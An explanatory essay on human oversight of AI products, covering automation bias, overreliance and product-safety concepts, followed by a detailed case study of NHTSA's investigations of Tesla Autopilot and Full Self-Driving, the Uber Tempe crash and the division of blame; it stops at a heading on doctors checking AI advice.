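# Human oversight of AI in products: how users and operators behave, and how safety assessment should allow for it

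## People as a safety measure: the basic ideas

Human oversight of AI means relying on a person to notice when an AI system is wrong and to step in. Manufacturers rely on it in cars, medical software, chatbots, toys and programming tools, and where they do, the product's safety depends partly on how the overseer behaves. The overseer may be a driver, a doctor, a parent, a software developer or a paid operator, and some overseers do not know they have this job.

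A satellite navigation device works out a route from a stored map, which can be old or wrong. A manufacturer can still sell it because the driver can see through the windscreen what the map leaves out. On most journeys this works so well that hardly anyone thinks of it as a safety arrangement. Yet some drivers have followed their devices into rivers, despite the strong evidence in front of them. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* counts these incidents among the documented cases of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

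Researchers usually use "oversight" to mean something more organised. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation designates people to monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk, trains them for the role, and judges the result by whether harms become rarer and milder. Nobody designates or trains the driver with the satnav. Because consumer products often rely on overseers who would fall outside this definition, there is good reason to look at what these people do as well as the instructions in the manual.

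### Where the person stands

A person *in the loop* must approve an AI output or action before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* watches while the AI acts by itself, and can intervene. Someone can also set limits in advance and leave the AI to run unattended, as the owner of a robot lawnmower does by marking the edge of the lawn.

The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the output waits until they act. With a person on the loop, the machine carries on unless they intervene, so an inattentive overseer gives no protection. Preset limits apply whether or not anyone is paying attention, but they cover only what someone thought of beforehand.

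People who ask for an output generally want to use it, so when they are inattentive they tend to approve it. This weakens the case for approval over watching, which in theory is safer because an inattentive approver merely causes a delay. The driver at the river was in the loop, since the car did not turn towards the water until the driver turned the wheel. Watching can fail too. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, described in the same newspaper column, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

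*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loop vocabulary does more harm than good. It traces the vocabulary to the engineering of remotely controlled machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller, instructions flow back to the moving parts, and a person can sit somewhere on that circuit. Software that recommends a decision about a patient or a loan has no such circuit. In ordinary speech, keeping someone in the loop means keeping them informed, without expecting them to act. A company can therefore advertise a "human in the loop" whether that person can veto decisions or is only copied in on an email. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing. Their complaint is fair, and their remedy is usable. They suggest asking who the person is, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect. The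 two loop terms are still useful for recording what the default is, but they are not evidence that anybody is safe.

Some oversight happens away from the moment of use. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching many cases for signs that the model's accuracy has drifted. They add a compliance layer, in which, for example, a hospital officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The developer has days or weeks to examine many cases, while the radiologist has one case to check and others waiting. The radiologist also has to oversee the product while using it, as anyone overseeing a consumer product normally does.

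### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight works if and only if the overseer can change what happens (causal power), understands the situation (epistemic access), is in command of their own attention and actions (self-control), and wants to do the job (fitting intentions). For people using a product, it helps to divide these conditions a little differently and treat time as a separate one.

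- A chance to see the error. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring gets worse when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. The satnav driver has an excellent view of the river by day and a poor one in fog.
- The knowledge to recognise it. Seeing a wrong number is no use to someone who does not know what the right one would look like. A person who asks an AI system a question because they do not know the answer is badly placed here.
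- Enough time between the first sign of trouble and the harm.
- Authority and means to act. This covers permission and a working control, and also the price of using it. If stopping the system costs an hour's work, people will stop it less often than they should.
- A reason to stay alert. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs work directly against this, as Gaube and colleagues note. When they documented oversight in a hiring process, they also found that having two official overseers created a risk that responsibility would spread out between them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting intentions, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes suitable intentions likelier.

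Because of the "if and only if", oversight is ineffective when any one condition is missing. For example, a perfectly informed driver cannot intervene if the steering wheel is locked. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, how much of each condition is enough depends on the context, so the same oversight might count as effective in one setting and not in another. The list is therefore better for exposing sham oversight than for certifying effective oversight, which requires measuring what overseers catch.

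### The ironies of automation

The classic account of why people do badly in this role is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little planned support.

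One of those tasks is watching. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants used to make operators write readings in a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

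The operator's other task is taking over. Physical skills fade without use, starting with fine control over the timing and size of actions, so an experienced operator who has spent a long period monitoring may have lost that proficiency. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a weak substitute because this knowledge grows through use and feedback. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm has no time to do this. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual and less distraction. These problems could go unnoticed in early automated plants because former manual operators ran them and still had their old skills.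 Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills. This leads to her last irony, that the systems that need a person least often may need the most investment in training that person.

Bainbridge also argues that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is applying its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the person has no sound basis for judging that either.

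These findings carry over only partly to AI products. The half-hour limit applies to waiting for rare events on a quiet display, so it fits a driver on an empty motorway much better than a doctor who reads one AI report after another. The argument about checking fits the doctor better, but it doesn't account for the fact that recognising a bad answer is sometimes far easier than producing a good one. For example, almost any driver can see that a route leads into a river, even though no driver could compute the quickest route across a strange city. Oversight has a decent chance of working when errors are that obvious. When an error looks exactly like a correct answer, as a subtly wrong drug dose does to a layperson, Bainbridge's argument applies in full.

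### Relying too much and relying too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. *Use* is operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little. *Abuse* is designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a user's lapse may originate in a design or management decision.

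*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both over-reliance and under-use. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) also describes under-use and over-reliance as common failings of human operators, so a manufacturer cannot assume that users will err in only one direction.

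Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Suppose an alarm catches 99 of every 100 real faults and sounds wrongly in 1 of every 100 checks where there is no fault. If one check in 10,000 has a fault, a million checks will contain 100 faults. The alarm will sound for 99 of them and for 9,999 of the 999,900 checks with no fault, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A user who starts to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but may then ignore a real fault. The designer's error was to set the alarm without considering how rare the fault is.

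Over-reliance has a similar logic. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually worked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, concludes that it arises when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. If one output in a thousand is wrong and each check takes a minute, a diligent checker finds an error about once every seventeen hours of checking, while other work waits. People move their attention to where it seems most useful, and they are usually right, so it would be wrong to call this laziness.

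Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, like the driver at the river. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system didn't indicate that action was needed, like the crew of the *Royal Majesty*. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues based an experiment on this distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They let participants get used to automation that worked, then exposed them to its first failure, either incorrect advice or missing advice. The researchers link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. This is a useful rule of thumb, although complacency and automation bias overlap enough that Parasuraman and Manzey looked for a single explanation for both.

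When scan-reading software marks healthy tissue as suspicious, the doctor can see the mark and question it. But if the software leaves a tumour unmarked, the doctor will find it only by searching the whole image independently. A test that contains only false marks would not show whether doctors find the tumours the software misses.

The goal is calibrated trust, which means that people rely on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Judging reliability in a particular case is hard, because a user who knows only that a system is right 95 per cent of the time cannot tell whether a given answer is among the 5 per cent that are wrong.

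### A minimum of product-safety vocabulary

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, and *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Boiling water in a kettle is a hazard, and the kettle's lid and base and the height of the worktop all affect the risk.

The *intended use* of a product is the use the manufacturer states for it. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as typing an address into a satnav at full speed. (Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean only over-reliance.) A *use error* is an act or omission by the user that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend and the user did not expect, such as taking the wrong exit because two arrows on the display look alike. A use error is not necessarily the user's fault, and often it is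 the display that needs fixing. Research on failing vigilance goes back to 1950, so a manufacturer can hardly claim that a user's inattention was unforeseeable.

The *hierarchy of controls* gives the order in which a manufacturer should reduce risks. Safe design comes first, then protective devices, then warnings and instructions. The order reflects how much each measure depends on people's behaviour. A design without the hazard protects everybody, and a guard or an automatic cut-out protects even people who are not thinking about the hazard, but a warning protects only a person who reads it, remembers it at the right moment and acts on it.

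A product that relies on its user's vigilance has the same weakness as a warning. The hazard is still there, no device guards against it, and safety depends on one person's attention at one moment. Often the measure is itself a warning, a line in the manual or on the start-up screen telling the user to supervise the system at all times. User vigilance therefore ranks at the bottom of the hierarchy, however prominent it is in the safety case.

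Bainbridge, writing about control rooms, arrived at much the same order. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure unfolds over several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and respond. If it is somewhat faster, operators can gain time with responses practised heavily on a simulator. Failures within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that they should not build the process. How much an overseer can contribute therefore depends on how fast a failure unfolds, which a manufacturer can estimate before anyone uses the product.

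Products can also move oversight up from the bottom step by including protective devices, which leave the person less to do. Examples are an alarm that sounds when the system meets a situation it can't handle, a sensor that checks whether the driver is watching, and a limit on what the AI may do without being asked. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault hides the trend until nobody can correct it. An AI system also hides its faults when its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

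### What people add

Human oversight is still useful, and lawmakers who require it, as the EU does for high-risk systems in Article 14 of its AI Act, have reasons. Unlike a warning label, a person can improvise. Written procedures never cover every possible failure, and in the plants Bainbridge described, operators filled the gaps. She concludes, more generously than her paper's reputation suggests, that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. They also bring context that no sensor records, such as that a patient is frightened or that a bridge closed last week.

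Aviation shows that people can oversee automation well when they are trained for it. According to The Straits Times, the industry learned from decades of experience with automation, some of it disastrous, to teach pilots how each automated mode works and how it can fail, and to have them occasionally fly by hand to keep up their skills. One simulator study in Bainbridge's survey found that pilots planned further ahead in an aircraft emergency with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. However, pilots are professionals with recurrent training, which the owner of a robot lawnmower doesn't have.

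The broadest statistical evidence is less favourable. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combinations did worse than the better of the two when the AI outperformed the human, and did better when it did not. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this comparison does not support that inference. Suppose a model improves from 80 to 95 correct answers in 100, and a doctor using it improves from 78 to 90. The pair has fallen further behind the model, but patients are better off. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for a safeguard meant to stop rare, severe errors. The review does undermine the assumption that adding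 a person can only help.

The remaining argument for oversight is accountability. A court or an employer can demand reasons from a person and impose consequences. But the person can also become what Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone", a part of the system that absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Don't blame me* (2026) says that moral responsibility typically requires that the person's actions led to the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. In its study, which involved a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These impressions do not settle whom a court should hold liable. But the two conditions for responsibility are very nearly the causal power and epistemic access that effective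 oversight requires. If a manufacturer's users can neither see an error nor stop it, they add little safety, and the manufacturer has a weak case for blaming them.

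## Tesla Autopilot: foreseeable misuse, a recall by software, and the division of blame

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes the pair as partial driving automation, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, so the driver is on the loop and must watch the road throughout.

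The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in 2021. Investigators of vehicle defects usually look for a part that fails, such as a brake hose that splits, but the typical Autopilot crash involved no broken part. The car met something the system could not handle, and the driver, who was supposed to intervene, did nothing or acted too late. NHTSA therefore had to decide whether a car can be defective because its manufacturer relied on drivers to pay attention when they predictably do not.

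### What the crash data showed

The investigation started with eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 and upgraded it in June 2022 to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, a deeper inquiry that can lead to a recall. Emergency vehicles are designed to be easy to see, and Fortune (2022) reported that, where video existed, drivers should have seen them an average of eight seconds before impact. A car travelling at 65 mph covers more than 230 metres in that time.

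Many of these drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes eleven such crashes. The drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all. Autopilot monitored attention mainly through the driver's hands, whereas BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system from Ford, uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. Hands are easy to sense, but drivers can keep them on the wheel without paying attention to the road.

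By August 2023 NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 of them because the data were too thin, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the remaining 467 fell into three types:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or soften it.
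- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road and left it.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car drifted off the road.

All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 belong to the first type. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 59 of these, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of the 59, at least ten seconds before. The driver had less than two seconds in only eight crashes. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. In 78 per cent, the driver steered that late or not at all. In one of the crashes, in North Carolina in March 2023, the driver hit a child who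 was getting off a school bus. In another, in Warrenton, Virginia, that July, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path.

These percentages come only from crashes. They exclude drivers who saw the lorry and braked in time, so they cannot show how often supervision fails per journey. But they make it hard to argue that the drivers who crashed usually had too little time to react. On an open road, five seconds is long enough for a driver who is looking ahead to brake hard.

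Drivers could also switch Autosteer off by accident. If the driver turned the wheel with enough force, Autosteer cancelled itself but the cruise control kept holding the car's speed, so a driver who did not notice was in a moving car that nobody was steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed within five seconds. The other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane-centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then shut off its own, even after a small correction, and NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

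NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among its competitors because it combined a weak check on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and did a great deal by itself. The agency said this resulted in a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. Treating misuse as foreseeable allows a regulator to accept that the driver behaved badly and still hold the manufacturer accountable for the design.

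### A recall without a visit to the garage

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, all those with Autosteer built up to that month. The defect, as Tesla described it, was that in certain circumstances the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla added that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

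The remedy was a software update sent to the cars over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the control. With this setting, an accidental steering override cancels the cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably and the driver can tell that something has changed.
- The car became stricter about attention when it approached traffic controls away from highways.
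- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the attention warning appeared in larger type and higher on the central screen.

Most of these changes rank low in the hierarchy of controls, since they only warn the driver sooner, more often or in bigger letters. The one-week suspension is closer to a protective device, but it takes effect only after a driver has misbehaved several times. Tesla did not take the obvious design measure of restricting Autosteer to the roads it was intended for. It had told NHTSA that these were controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, except for the city-streets version. After the update, drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, like the one in Warrenton, though the system required them to pay more attention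 there.

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental switch-offs. All three types of crash were therefore still happening, but the count alone proves little about how well the remedy worked. Nearly two million cars had the new software, and even a remedy that prevented half of all such crashes would have left some.

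The other grounds for doubt were stronger. NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera, compared cars before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it. The single-pull setting, meant to prevent the accidental switch-offs, was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy" (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). Missy Cummings of George Mason University was sceptical of the whole approach, saying that a driver can face forward with open eyes and be "a million miles away", and that no monitoring technology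 can force anyone to pay attention.

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated about 90 per cent of the recalled cars by the first quarterly report and 98.8 per cent by the end of 2025. Recalls that need a mechanic rarely come close to that rate. But these figures cover only installation of the update. An updated car still lacks the protection against accidental switch-offs if its owner has never opened the menu.

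NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened inquiry RQ24009, also raises the question of why Tesla left some related updates out of the recall, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads. As of November 2026 the inquiry appears to be still open, with no published conclusion. The most important question about the recall, whether drivers now supervise Autopilot better, has gone unanswered for more than two and a half years.

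### Full Self-Driving, with supervision

Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights. Despite its name, it is also a Level 2 system, and the driver has the same duty to watch. Supervising FSD is more demanding than supervising Autopilot, because a city street contains more to check and the system's mistakes are more varied.

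FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road, and glare, fog and airborne dust can obscure their view. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was degraded and alert the driver. NHTSA has been investigating that software since October 2024. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

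In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software had missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had raised no alert until immediately before impact. These drivers got no useful warning, though it is less clear whether they should have needed one. In thick fog a driver can see that visibility is poor, and may reasonably be expected to doubt the cameras. But low sun can dazzle a camera while the driver, behind a sun visor, sees the road normally and has no reason to think that the car has stopped detecting the vehicle ahead. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to Tesla that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for the time between each stage of a failure, from the obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it, sounding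 the alert and handing over. An engineer could use those times to work out whether a driver has any chance of responding.

Tesla began developing an improved version of the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told investors in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the problem of glare, but NHTSA noted in March 2026 that it did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. Nine crashes among three million vehicles is few, but the true number is probably higher. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

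In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, PE25012, into FSD breaking traffic law, after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. By December it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the manufacturer and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In these cases the driver may see the road clearly but not know what the car is about to do. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light with FSD engaged. The driver can see that the light is red, but doesn't know that the car has misread it until the car pulls away, and by then it may already be in the junction.

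NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla to state by 23 February 2026 how long before each violation the first alert came, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reported that many of the drivers said they had received no warning before the car behaved erratically. These are complaints, and a driver who has just run a red light has a motive to blame the car. The vehicle logs could settle the matter.

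In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, also wrote to Tesla about a function that appeared to recommend FSD to drivers whom the car presumed to be drowsy. A Level 2 system depends on an alert human, and this function would bring it in when the driver is least alert, although a tired person who is going to drive home anyway might do better with a system that keeps the car in its lane. Topka warned that the function could promote over-reliance and suggest that the car can drive safely without continuous monitoring. She also cited two statements that Tesla or its representatives made in August 2025, one promising an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention" and the other promising fewer "nags" from the system. Tesla still told drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

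### What the names promise

Drivers form a view of what a system can do before they read the manual, which they may never read. NHTSA objected to the word "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, and may lead people to think the system is more capable than it is. It observed that competitors tend to use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" goes further than "Autopilot", although "Supervised" contradicts most of what the rest of the name implies.

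It is hard to say how much the names contribute to crashes. NHTSA said only that the terminology "may" mislead, and it did not try to separate the effect of the name from that of thousands of uneventful miles, which would make most people complacent whatever the system was called. Courts have proceeded without that evidence. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing around Autopilot. Buyers have also sued in federal court over what they call false promises about self-driving. Tesla wants the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to break up that class action because nobody has shown that every buyer saw the webpage in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. This is a serious legal argument, but a safety assessor can largely ignore it, because a driver who never saw the webpage still knows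 what the product is called.

### Tesla's defence and its statistics

Tesla has consistently said that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. In the recall filing it called the driver "the operator of the vehicle". This position has some merit, since NHTSA itself assumed, in analysing the frontal crashes, that an attentive driver would have avoided them or made them less severe. Tesla infers from this that the inattentive driver caused the crash, while NHTSA infers that a system which needs constant attention must do more to keep drivers attentive. They can both be right about the same crash, but a regulator deciding whether to order a change to two million cars has good reason to concentrate on what the system should do.

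The company also argues that its technology makes driving safer overall. Its chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes. If such figures were sound, they would be a powerful defence. The system could save lives on balance even if drivers sometimes stopped watching, and restrictions that made people switch it off would then lead to some deaths.

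In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized these figures in a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), which draws largely on a Reuters investigation. Their most damaging point is that Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed for its own cars, but crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away for everyone else's, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. If, for illustration, tow-aways were twice as common as airbag crashes, Tesla's crash rate would appear to be half that of an equally safe fleet. Tesla could have used the same measure for both groups, because federal data on airbag crashes existed.

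Tesla also compared its cars with the average car on American roads, which is much older and lacks many modern safety features. A fairer comparison would use recent cars from other manufacturers, or the same Teslas driven on similar roads with FSD switched off.

The senators' objection to Tesla's time window is sound in principle, though it may matter less in practice. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes the wheel to correct an FSD error and crashes six seconds later, Tesla would not attribute the crash to FSD. But of the 55 accidental Autopilot switch-offs that NHTSA studied, 43 led to a crash in under five seconds, so a five-second window would have missed only about a fifth.

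Some crashes also go unreported, because Tesla learns of them largely through data that the cars transmit, which requires a mobile signal and an intact antenna. NHTSA found in 2024 that Tesla mostly received data for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. It also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry.

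This criticism discredits Tesla's evidence but does not show that FSD is more dangerous than an unaided driver. NHTSA cannot settle the question because it does not require manufacturers to report how many miles their systems drive. Outsiders cannot easily study individual crashes either, since Tesla routinely redacts the details from its reports as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, met the same obstacle in November, when federal records listed three more fatal crashes with one of the systems reported as engaged. Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and its driver together. If FSD users crash less often than other people, the reason could be good software or vigilant drivers correcting its mistakes.

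### Tempe and the Florida Keys

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary, was looking down, and her phone had been streaming a television programme.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found many problems with the job Uber had given her. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had built in a one-second delay before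 its own system would brake hard. The alert to the operator sounded about 0.2 seconds before the collision, far too late for anyone to react. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it did little to check whether the remaining operator was watching the road. The Board listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors.

Prosecutors did not divide responsibility in this way. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

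*Benavides v. Tesla* came out differently. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went past a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying the American outlet Electrek.

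The jury set compensation for the victims at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million for its one-third share of the fault. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company owed about $243 million in total. Punitive damages punish conduct and do not depend on shares of fault, so a defendant with a third of the blame can owe far more than the total compensation.

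Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and no defect in the car did (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and its braking, and this helps Tesla's argument considerably. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way. The plaintiffs rely on that kind of belief. They maintain that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

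Others have taken sides in the appeal. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation under Florida law. That would reduce them to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' association objects to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports the reply of an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, that such liability gives companies a reason to build safer products. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, so the verdict is not yet a settled guide to how courts will divide blame.

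### Who serves as the crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which an operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what the automated system did. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the person inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused more on operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

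An operator is a moral crumple zone only if they take the blame while the system is spared, and if they had too little control to deserve that blame. People who use the term tend to forget the second condition. A drunk driver who goes to prison for a crash takes all the blame, but isn't a moral crumple zone because the driver had enough control to deserve it.

Tempe fits the first part very well. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although investigators had documented a string of decisions by her employer, Uber, that made the crash more likely. The second part fits less well. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the Safety Board thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. But Uber had asked one person to watch an uneventful road, night after night, for a failure that hardly ever came, which is a task people do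 badly. She had real control at any given moment, but it was much less dependable over a whole shift. It seems fairest to say that she deserved part of the blame, and that Uber arguably shared the criminal blame but escaped it.

The *Benavides* jury held McGee mostly responsible but also made Tesla pay, on evidence about the car's design and marketing as well as his driving, so it did not use him as a crumple zone. If Tesla's main argument on appeal succeeded, all of the fault would move to McGee, which would be closer to Elish's pattern. The fit would still be imperfect, because McGee was pressing the accelerator while he felt around for a phone and so had a great deal of influence over the outcome.

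A better candidate would be one of the FSD drivers in the visibility investigation, if NHTSA's suspicions about those crashes prove correct. Such a driver is looking at the road, gets no sign that the cameras have failed, and learns of the problem a moment before impact, but is still responsible under the manual.

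## Doctors checking AI advice: experiments in which the AI was wrong

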